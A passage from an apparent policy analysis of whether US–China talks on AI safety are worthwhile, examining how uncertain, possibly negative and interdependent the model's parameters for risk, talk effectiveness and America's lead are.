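All the figures are guesses, and r is probably the worst of them. Experts have at least given numbers for p in surveys, but the evidence on whether talks change Chinese conduct consists mostly of participants' recollections and dates that are consistent with an effect. A person could defend an r of 0.01% or 10%, and changing r within that range is enough to reverse most of the results.

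Some of the figures could be negative. Talks would increase the danger if safer systems encouraged people to take more risks, as RAND's example of nuclear locks suggests. Talks would strengthen America's lead if officials learned more about Chinese weaknesses than they gave away, as the former officials quoted by Chow expect. A leak might also shorten the lead without ending it, for example from eight months to seven.

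The figures also depend on one another. Refusing to talk could make both countries race harder, which would raise p. Faster AI progress would also raise p, but it would raise D too, by making a lead more decisive. If p went from 2% to 10% and D from 20 to 100, both sides of the sum would be 0.10. Someone who came to expect faster progress could therefore become much more worried without gaining a new reason to favor or oppose talks.
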